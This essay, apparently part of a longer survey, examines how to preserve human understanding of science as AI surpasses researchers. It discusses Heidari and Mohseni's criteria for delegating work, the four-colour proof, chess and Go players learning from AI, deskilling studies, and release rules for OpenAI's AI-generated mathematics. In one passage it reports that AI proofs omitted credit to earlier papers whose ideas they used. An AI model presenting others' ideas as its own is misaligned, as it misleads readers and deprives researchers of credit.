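In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but gives no reasons. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. They think people should use its answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or carry on the research if the oracle went away.

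They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument for keeping human researchers would still apply if AI's present faults disappeared. Many other arguments rely on those faults and get weaker as models improve.

Their principle is that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, which people pursue for human ends. "Collective" means that no single person has to understand everything, as long as the understanding is spread among people who can question one another. "Durable" means that each generation teaches the next, which an archive of correct results can't do. They divide understanding into three abilities:

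- *Comprehension*: people can explain a claim, its assumptions, its methods and its limits.
- *Critical assessment*: people can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
- *Capability retention*: people can still do the work without depending on a particular AI system.

In the earlier example of a drug for a deadly infection, a doctor may understand a good AI-written account of how the drug works. Finding a mistake in that account takes a biochemist who knows the field, and looking for a replacement drug without AI takes a laboratory whose researchers have kept in practice. Heidari and Mohseni think relying too much on AI mostly threatens critical assessment and capability, since people can often still follow an explanation.

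They give three reasons human understanding matters. It is valuable for its own sake. People also need it to notice and correct failures, including AI's own, because a check that relies entirely on AI isn't independent of it. And a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on. The second reason is probably the most persuasive to someone who just wants cures, but it would also weaken the most if people could confirm that AI was reliable and shared their aims.

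### Deciding what to hand over

From this principle Heidari and Mohseni derive a test with two parts:

1. *Human understanding.* Researchers may hand a task to AI only if people in their field can still explain the results, argue for them and challenge them without its help, and won't lose the skills that this takes.
2. *Human direction.* Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

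Suppose a team wants to combine all the published trials of the drug, and a search returns 5,000 abstracts. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do the searching and screening, because in a systematic review most of the understanding comes from putting the results together. The team would still have to judge whether a trial in intensive care can be combined with one in outpatients. Patients and health services would help decide whether deaths or side effects matter more. Trainees would screen abstracts by hand until they could recognise a bad trial themselves.

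Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an opinion before asking a chatbot, so Heidari and Mohseni mostly avoid rules about that. They would instead have a named person answer for each conclusion. A reviewer could then ask that person to explain, without AI, why the team left out a particular trial. If the person can't, the team has handed over too much to AI.

Giving the same kind of task to AI can work in one field and fail in another. An ethnographer learns about a community by building relationships with its members, so using an AI interviewer would change the research. In mathematics, people who wrote a proof lose little by having AI check it in Lean. If AI also wrote the proof, people are left with only a verified finding, as Moshkovitz found with the Unique Games Conjecture.

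Heidari and Mohseni disclose that the wording of their own paper's two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, although Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. By their standard, this is fine if they can defend the wording themselves.

The test doesn't specify how many people have to understand a result, or how well. A result that five specialists can explain might pass in one field and worry people in another. Heidari and Mohseni expect each field to decide these questions for itself.

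### Lives, trust and other objections

If AI working alone could find a cure two years sooner for a disease that kills 50,000 people a year, insisting that people be able to follow the research could mean 100,000 more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test would still let doctors use a treatment that works in trials. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would also let a society proceed without understanding in exceptional emergencies.

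This mostly answers the objection about using treatments, but not the one about paying for research. They concede that money spent explaining a drug that already works can't be spent finding the next one. An explanation can save lives too, for example by showing which patients the drug will harm. When nobody expects such a benefit, understanding for its own sake seems a weak reason to delay a cure.

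Another objection is that scientists already accept most of what they know on trust. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that its reliability be established. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a biologist trusts a statistician, the statistician understands the method, and others can question her and hold her responsible. When nobody understands an AI result, no person can fill that role. Their reply succeeds with respect to understanding, but it doesn't show that people fail to *know* what a reliable AI tells them. Knowing may be enough for someone deciding whether to take the vaccine.

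If an AI system can explain and criticise claims as well as any scientist, perhaps it could be the colleague who understands, and it is not obvious why the scientific community has to be human. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when people have it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since their principle already specifies *human* understanding. Their better argument is that a community whose only experts are AI systems can't check those systems, as long as people can't confirm an AI system's reliability and aims without relying on AI. They accept that this argument would be weaker if researchers solved alignment and could verify the solution, and that communities might one day have to share decisions with AI systems that could answer for their claims as scientists do.

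Scientists often rely on methods they no longer understand themselves. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistics software does. But specialists and toolmakers still understood those calculations after most people stopped doing them. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the result, while AI can take over the judging as well. AI could therefore remove understanding from the whole scientific community, though whether it does will depend on how much people go on learning.

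One objection to human direction is that an AI system that knew perfectly what people valued might choose research questions better than funders do now. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison is convincing for large choices, such as whether to put ageing or malaria first. It matters much less for choosing the next experiment, and Heidari and Mohseni would let AI make many routine choices. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, takes a similar view of mathematics, and wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking, as spectators would, what will happen to it.

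### The four-colour theorem and what proofs are for

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century ago, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer in 1976. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map without giving two adjacent regions the same colour. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) traces the problem back to the 1850s.

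Appel and Haken's proof starts by supposing that some map needs five colours. There would then be a smallest such map. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer checked that each arrangement could be replaced by something simpler, giving a smaller map that still needed five colours. But there can't be such a map smaller than the smallest one, so no map needs five colours.

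No person could survey all the cases, and mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four-color theorem or merely shown it to be true. *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (Thurston, 1994) argued that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about the result.

Later events partly support him. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, which left very little doubt. Yet in 2009 the computer scientist Richard Lipton was still asking, in *The Four Color Theorem*, whether there was a proof that people could check.

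Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the 1976 proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. Someone who follows the outline above knows roughly why the theorem holds without checking any cases, but an AI proof may come with no such outline.

Thurston remarked that "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He wanted mathematicians to ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics" instead of how they prove theorems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) applies this view to AI. Bessis, a former research mathematician, distinguishes official mathematics (formal deductions from axioms) from secret mathematics (the intuitions and mental habits that let people invent and use mathematics).

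One of Bessis's examples is a theorem he considers his second-best result, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem, and it was the solution that permanently raised his standing. In his view, mathematicians created value by introducing concepts, but the profession rewarded them for theorems. This worked reasonably well while people had to develop concepts to prove hard theorems. AI can now supply the theorems without anyone learning the concepts.

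Not all mathematicians share Thurston's view. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his paper with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe their work very differently. And an engineer who needs a theorem for a calculation may not need the ideas behind it. But Bessis's argument depends only on the weaker claim that understanding is a large part of what mathematicians value. Mathematicians' long dissatisfaction with a correct proof of the four-colour theorem supports that claim.

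### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If people can learn from superhuman systems, they will understand some of the findings that they could otherwise only verify. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn from AlphaZero, a system that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

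For any position, AlphaZero's neural network computes a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, *v*. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple *v* such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a worse one. The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the concept is something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

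The researchers then removed the 97.6% of candidate concepts that they could not teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games could account for them too well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and afterwards tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

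| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, there would be eight or more rises among the ten changes about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves, and the study had no comparison group that practised with ordinary puzzles. The concepts were also the small fraction that had already proved teachable to a machine, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

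It is also unclear how far the grandmasters understood what they had learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the opposing king so that it can sacrifice its queen several moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but they acknowledge that this description may be incomplete. Someone who can find such moves but cannot explain what connects them has gained a skill, but only part of what Heidari and Mohseni mean by comprehension.

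### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning. If KataGo's best move gave a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97.

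The quality of Go play barely changed for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and superhuman programs became available the next year. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. In the researchers' statistical model, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points, while new moves improved by about 1.1 and became nearly as good as familiar ones.

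Players might just have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where that wouldn't help. They also found improvement in moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in moves right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

The timing alone can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but a natural experiment also suggests that it did. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also describes another study, which found that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years and that younger players gained more.

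Human go players are still much weaker than the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Games are unusually well suited to learning from AI. A Go player can try a move, get an evaluation within seconds and repeat this thousands of times, under rules that never change. A biologist who wants to learn from an AI system's hypothesis may wait months for one result. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, but it doesn't show a mathematician which steps contain the important ideas. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*, Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped prepare a readable version of the unit-distance proof, said that leading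 AI models tend to explain the easy parts at length and hurry through the hard ones.

Mathematicians have still learned from AI proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University recalls that people applied the techniques from the unit-distance proof to the sum-product problem a week later. The AI result on non-sofic groups had connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. Soon after OpenAI's August release, the two published a simpler argument that went further. Thom told the Post that the new concepts had come from people working with the proof, not from the AI. These few successes came from people who were already experts, so they don't show how newcomers would fare.

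### Skills that people stop practising

Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, some of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things scored much higher on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

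Heidari and Mohseni also cite *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), in which Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. So AI help need not prevent learning, but students can't use their performance with that help to judge how much they have learned.

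Experienced people may lose skills too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. But the doctors seem to have become worse at finding adenomas themselves, a skill they would need to notice when the AI had missed one.

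All three studies measured individuals over fairly short periods. A community can preserve a skill that some members lose if others keep it and teach it, so the larger danger is that too few people ever learn it.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described how this could happen in a talk at OpenAI in August 2026. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, calls it a story about what might follow if certain trends continue, and not a prediction:

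- In 2026, mathematicians post many more papers, but ask and answer fewer questions on MathOverflow, a site where they help one another.
- In 2027, universities still reward papers, so the best career strategy is to have AI choose conjectures, settle them and check the work. Hardly anyone reads the results, often not even the named author.
- In 2028, formalisation becomes cheap, and AI repairs many errors in the literature. Mathematicians can trust old theorems, but find it harder to trust the ideas in the papers, because the formal proofs may use different ones.
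- From 2029, AI also builds theories and poses the questions, and it is unclear who trains the next generation.

Some of this was already happening when Litt gave the talk. Three groups had found very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time, at least two of them with AI. Several colleagues had told him they no longer discussed unfinished work, because AI can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. The later years are more speculative, since they depend on universities not changing what they reward. Litt told The Washington Post that he considers a complete loss of expertise unlikely. But in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) he writes that the gloomy outcome is plausibly the default if academic mathematics doesn't adapt.

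Universities could start by changing how they assess students and job candidates. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that hiring and graduate education rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. Heidari and Mohseni also want doctoral students to defend their methods aloud and carry out analyses live. Examiners wouldn't need to find out who had used AI, because students who had used it to learn would do well and only those who had let it do all their thinking would struggle.

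Better examinations will help only if people want to take them. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* argues that very few people can keep up an activity for long on intrinsic motivation alone, because people also care about being useful and about status. Go players still have human opponents to beat, but mathematicians may find it harder to see the point of ten years' training if AI could prove their theorems in an afternoon.

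A shortage of new experts would be easy to overlook at first. Suppose a field has 800 experts, evenly spread over careers of 40 years, so that 20 retire each year. If it trains only five replacements a year, it loses 15 people in the first year, less than 2% of the total. After 20 years it has 500 experts, and after 40 years only 200, all of whom trained after training was cut.

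## Rules for releasing and using AI discoveries

In 2026, mathematicians proposed most of the rules for handling AI discoveries, because they were the first to receive more results than they could read. Journals, universities and funders can impose some of these rules on researchers, but nobody can yet impose them on the companies that release results by the hundred.

### The Leiden Declaration

Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. They spent eight months drafting it after a conference at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

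Under the declaration, anyone who uses AI in a paper should list the tools, find and credit the earlier work behind the AI's ideas, and take personal responsibility for any mistakes. Professional societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. They might also require authors to describe in human terms any central argument that AI found.

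This might add a day's work for a mathematician who has AI prove one lemma, but it is much harder to apply to OpenAI's October release. If two referees spent 40 hours each on every one of the 722 manuscripts, the reviews would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work. The rule about responsibility also depends on a human author being able to answer for the argument, which hardly anyone could do for the October results.

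### What the advisory group asked for

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

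Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. According to AGMAI, they are unpaid and have no power to make decisions at any company. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing limiting what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, announced that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. As its urgent first task, the group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results, and it received over 600 replies.

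AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. It covers the case the Leiden Declaration leaves open. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish and explain it in the usual way. If nobody understands it, the company must take responsibility for making sure people eventually do. The company should help pay for that work, but mathematicians should decide how to do it.

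OpenAI released its results a week later and wrote that it had drawn on this advice. It followed some of the recommendations only in part:

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and called such tests important |
| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
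| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computation used |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Published statistics on the problems it had attempted |
| Write clear introductions and cite related work | Promised better writing and citations in future releases |
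| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean proofs for many results and promised more |
| Fund the work of understanding, and let existing nonprofits choose what to support | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

Ten summaries cover fewer than 3% of the 372 problems. The postponed improvements to the writing may matter more to readers. AGMAI argues that language models can easily make large improvements to a first draft, so companies should make them before release. The evening Dana Moshkovitz spent on the Unique Games proof supports that view, since OpenAI's own model Astra could assemble the statement she was looking for.

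The promised workshops could help a lot, but OpenAI has an interest in which results attract attention. If it chose the topics, it might favour results that advertise its models over those that mathematicians most need to understand. The group's proposal would leave that choice to institutions that already distribute research money.

### The objection to the October release

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It objected mainly that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's first request, to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

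OpenAI did set that request aside. It argues that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists, and says it is working towards releasing the model. But the advisory group also wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible. The group's advice therefore supports the association's objection to how OpenAI produced the results more than it supports any objection to publishing them.

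Scott Aaronson replied that mathematical problems are open to anyone who wants to try them. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody had asked for the work, but a less convincing one to the complaint about private models. A problem is hardly open to everyone on equal terms if one company's model can solve it in three hours and nobody else can use that model. Alonso (2026) notes in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* that the advisory group also wants fair access to the technology, to prevent a hierarchy in science worldwide.

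### Credit and unpublished work

AI systems also tend to present other people's ideas as their own. In *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Wood told Scientific American that mathematicians examining May's unit-distance proof recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the proof did not credit. She said a person who knew those papers and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice". The advisory group's rule would require the company to search the literature and cite such papers, even if its model had found the ideas independently.

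Unpublished ideas are harder to protect. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September led to a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. One participant made allegations about private conversations, including that Levent Alpöge was excluded because he worked at Anthropic and that the participant received what he took as threats to his own career. OpenAI disputes his account, and TNW reported the allegations without verifying them.

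A mathematician who discusses a half-finished proof with a chatbot has to trust the chatbot's company not to use the proof. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) proposes that unpublished research should be protected by default, and that nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research. A company that followed these principles could not, for example, read a customer's conversation about a promising method and then set its own agents to work on the same problem.

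Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept to this. They can check a published Lean proof without the company's model, but they can't rerun a private model to see whether it would have found the proof without somebody's unpublished idea. The advisory group wants companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem. That would help, but each company would still write its own account. An independent auditor could compare the account with internal records, as METR did in its study of AI research at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted much of that evidence before publication.

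### Rules for results that nobody understands

Companies' release practices are only part of the problem, because other people then have to decide how to use the results. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for findings that people have verified but do not yet understand:

- *Labelling.* A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether anyone can explain why it holds.
- *Dependence.* Anyone whose argument relies on such a finding says so.
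- *Building understanding.* Funders pay for the work of explaining these findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- *Priority.* This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what research is for.

Consider again the AI-proposed drug that halved deaths from an infection in a large trial, and the Unique Games theorem from OpenAI's October release:

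| Rule | The drug | The Unique Games theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The drug works in adults, but nobody knows how | Lean has checked the proof, but nobody can yet explain it |
| Dependence | A proposal to try the drug in children notes that its mechanism is unknown | A paper that uses the theorem notes that nobody understands the proof |
| Building understanding | Biochemists get grants to find the mechanism | Theorists get time and credit for writing a readable proof |
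| Priority | High, since an unknown danger could kill patients | Lower, unless many important results depend on it |

Patients could still receive the drug, but its label would warn doctors that they have little basis for predicting its effects outside the group in the trial. Ripasudil, the eye treatment that the AI system Robin proposed, would not qualify for this label yet, because its benefit in patients is still unverified.

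The theorem's label should also record whether an expert has compared the Lean statement with the conjecture. Heidari and Mohseni's rule covers only whether people can explain the result, so a reader could take "verified but not understood" to mean that someone had checked the statement too.

Declaring dependence makes it easier to trace the consequences of a mistake. When a sign error forced OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, anyone who had relied on them needed to know. Declaring dependence would also encourage researchers to depend on as little as possible. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz says that OpenAI also has direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications. One application concerns Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A researcher who needs only the Max Cut result could cite its direct proof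 instead of relying on the full theorem.

The drug would usually take priority. If 200,000 people took it each year and an undiscovered interaction killed one in 1,000 of them, 200 people would die each year until somebody found the problem. A mistake in the theorem's formal statement would mostly waste researchers' time. But some theorems would take priority over most drugs. One of OpenAI's August results concerns a lattice problem related to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and a mistake in it could matter to anyone choosing how to protect private data.

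### Skipping understanding in an emergency

Using an unexplained drug that has passed its trials requires no exception to these rules. Heidari and Mohseni reserve their emergency exception for cases where researchers skip the work of understanding altogether, for example by letting AI run the investigation and interpret the results because a faster answer would save many lives. They set four conditions:

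1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide through a democratic process.
3. Researchers disclose that they have set understanding aside.
4. The results get priority for later explanation.

Suppose a new infection is killing thousands of people a day. A parliament could allow AI systems to choose compounds, design experiments and interpret data without waiting for scientists to follow their reasoning. People would still decide what the research was for and who received the first doses. Once the crisis eased, explaining the resulting drug would take priority over explaining most other findings.

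A democratic decision could take too long. If infections doubled every week, there would be 16 times as many by the end of a four-week debate. A parliament could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency and who may declare one. A theorem would almost never qualify as an emergency, because waiting for an explanation of its proof usually harms no one.

### Hold results back, publish them or slow down

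People who agree that understanding matters disagree about how fast discoveries should arrive. Some arguments support holding results back until people can absorb them. Alper and colleagues object to companies announcing results on market timelines before mathematicians can evaluate them. Heidari and Mohseni think that releasing results faster than a community can examine them hinders understanding.

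The unit-distance proof in May is a good example of how briefly delaying an announcement can help. Nine mathematicians published a simpler, human-checked version on the day OpenAI announced the proof, so others could start building on it at once. A delay also gives experts time to find mistakes before anyone relies on the result.

Long delays are much harder to defend. In the earlier example, experts who could judge ten claims a month had a backlog of 5,880 after a year. A company that withheld each claim until they had judged it would need 49 years to clear that backlog, even if it produced no new claims. Secrecy also affects outside researchers. Rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Others might have spent the weeks of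 secrecy on problems that the model had already solved.

The argument for publishing AI proofs at once, with honest labels, is that people can't start to understand a proof they haven't seen. The advisory group wants prompt release, with a clear statement of how much of each proof is formalised. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it has for some human proofs. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

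This approach works only if enough people interpret the findings. Labels can keep readers from mistaking a verified finding for an understood one, but they don't increase the number of experts available to interpret it.

The third option is to slow the development of the AI systems themselves. MacAskill supports a pause at about human level, and Wei Dai thinks some philosophical risks may need one lasting decades. The best argument for slowing development is that release rules take effect only after the results exist, when people are already behind. The Leiden Declaration took eight months to draft, while OpenAI released 722 manuscripts 39 days after it started training its model. Terence Tao wants mathematicians to overhaul their culture and practices by the end of 2026, but he says, "I wish we had more time to do this slowly" (quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial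 intelligence*).

But slowing development could also delay cures, and a slowdown by one company might only let another take the lead. Alfes and colleagues similarly argue that blanket bans on AI in research would not permanently stop its use and could lead people to hide it.

The right pace probably depends on the kind of result. Mathematicians can publish a labelled theorem at little risk once experts have checked the formal statement, which would take perhaps a few weeks. If AI found a fast way to break widely used encryption, there would be a stronger reason to delay publishing the details while people replaced the encryption. Moral questions have no accepted way to verify the answers, so labels or a short delay would not help much, and the case for slowing development is strongest there.

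### Which rules bind companies

| Rule or proposal | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Nobody, unless a journal, society or funder makes its recommendations a condition |
| The advisory group's recommendations | Nobody; each company decides for itself |
| Heidari and Mohseni's labels and emergency conditions | Nobody, until journals, funders or governments adopt them |
| Drug-approval laws | Any company that wants to sell a drug, whether or not AI found it |
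| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet, because it is still a proposal |

The drug and the theorem differ most in the rules for releasing them. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence, but it can publish 722 manuscripts whenever it likes. Alper and colleagues point out that mathematicians have a recognised role in universities and public policy but no comparable role in companies' decisions.

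Voluntary rules still have some effect. OpenAI consulted mathematicians after thousands of them protested, and it published more about its methods than it might have otherwise. But it could decline the most burdensome request, to stop using private models on advanced problems, and face no penalty except criticism.

Universities and funders have more power over researchers. At a summit in October, 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry recommended changing academic incentives and giving people credit for large collaborations, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Departments can use some of the recommendations in hiring now. For instance, a department could count a clear explanation of an AI proof as heavily as a new theorem, which would give young mathematicians a reason to write such explanations.

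Governments could go further and set binding rules for the companies. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so the proposal is relevant to AI research as well as the resulting products.

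If countries turn the compact into law, they will have to define oversight precisely. A rule that a person must approve each result would be easy to meet, because somebody could approve a 17-million-line proof without understanding any of it. A stricter law could require companies to give independent experts access to their records and get those experts' approval before acting on results that could cause serious harm.
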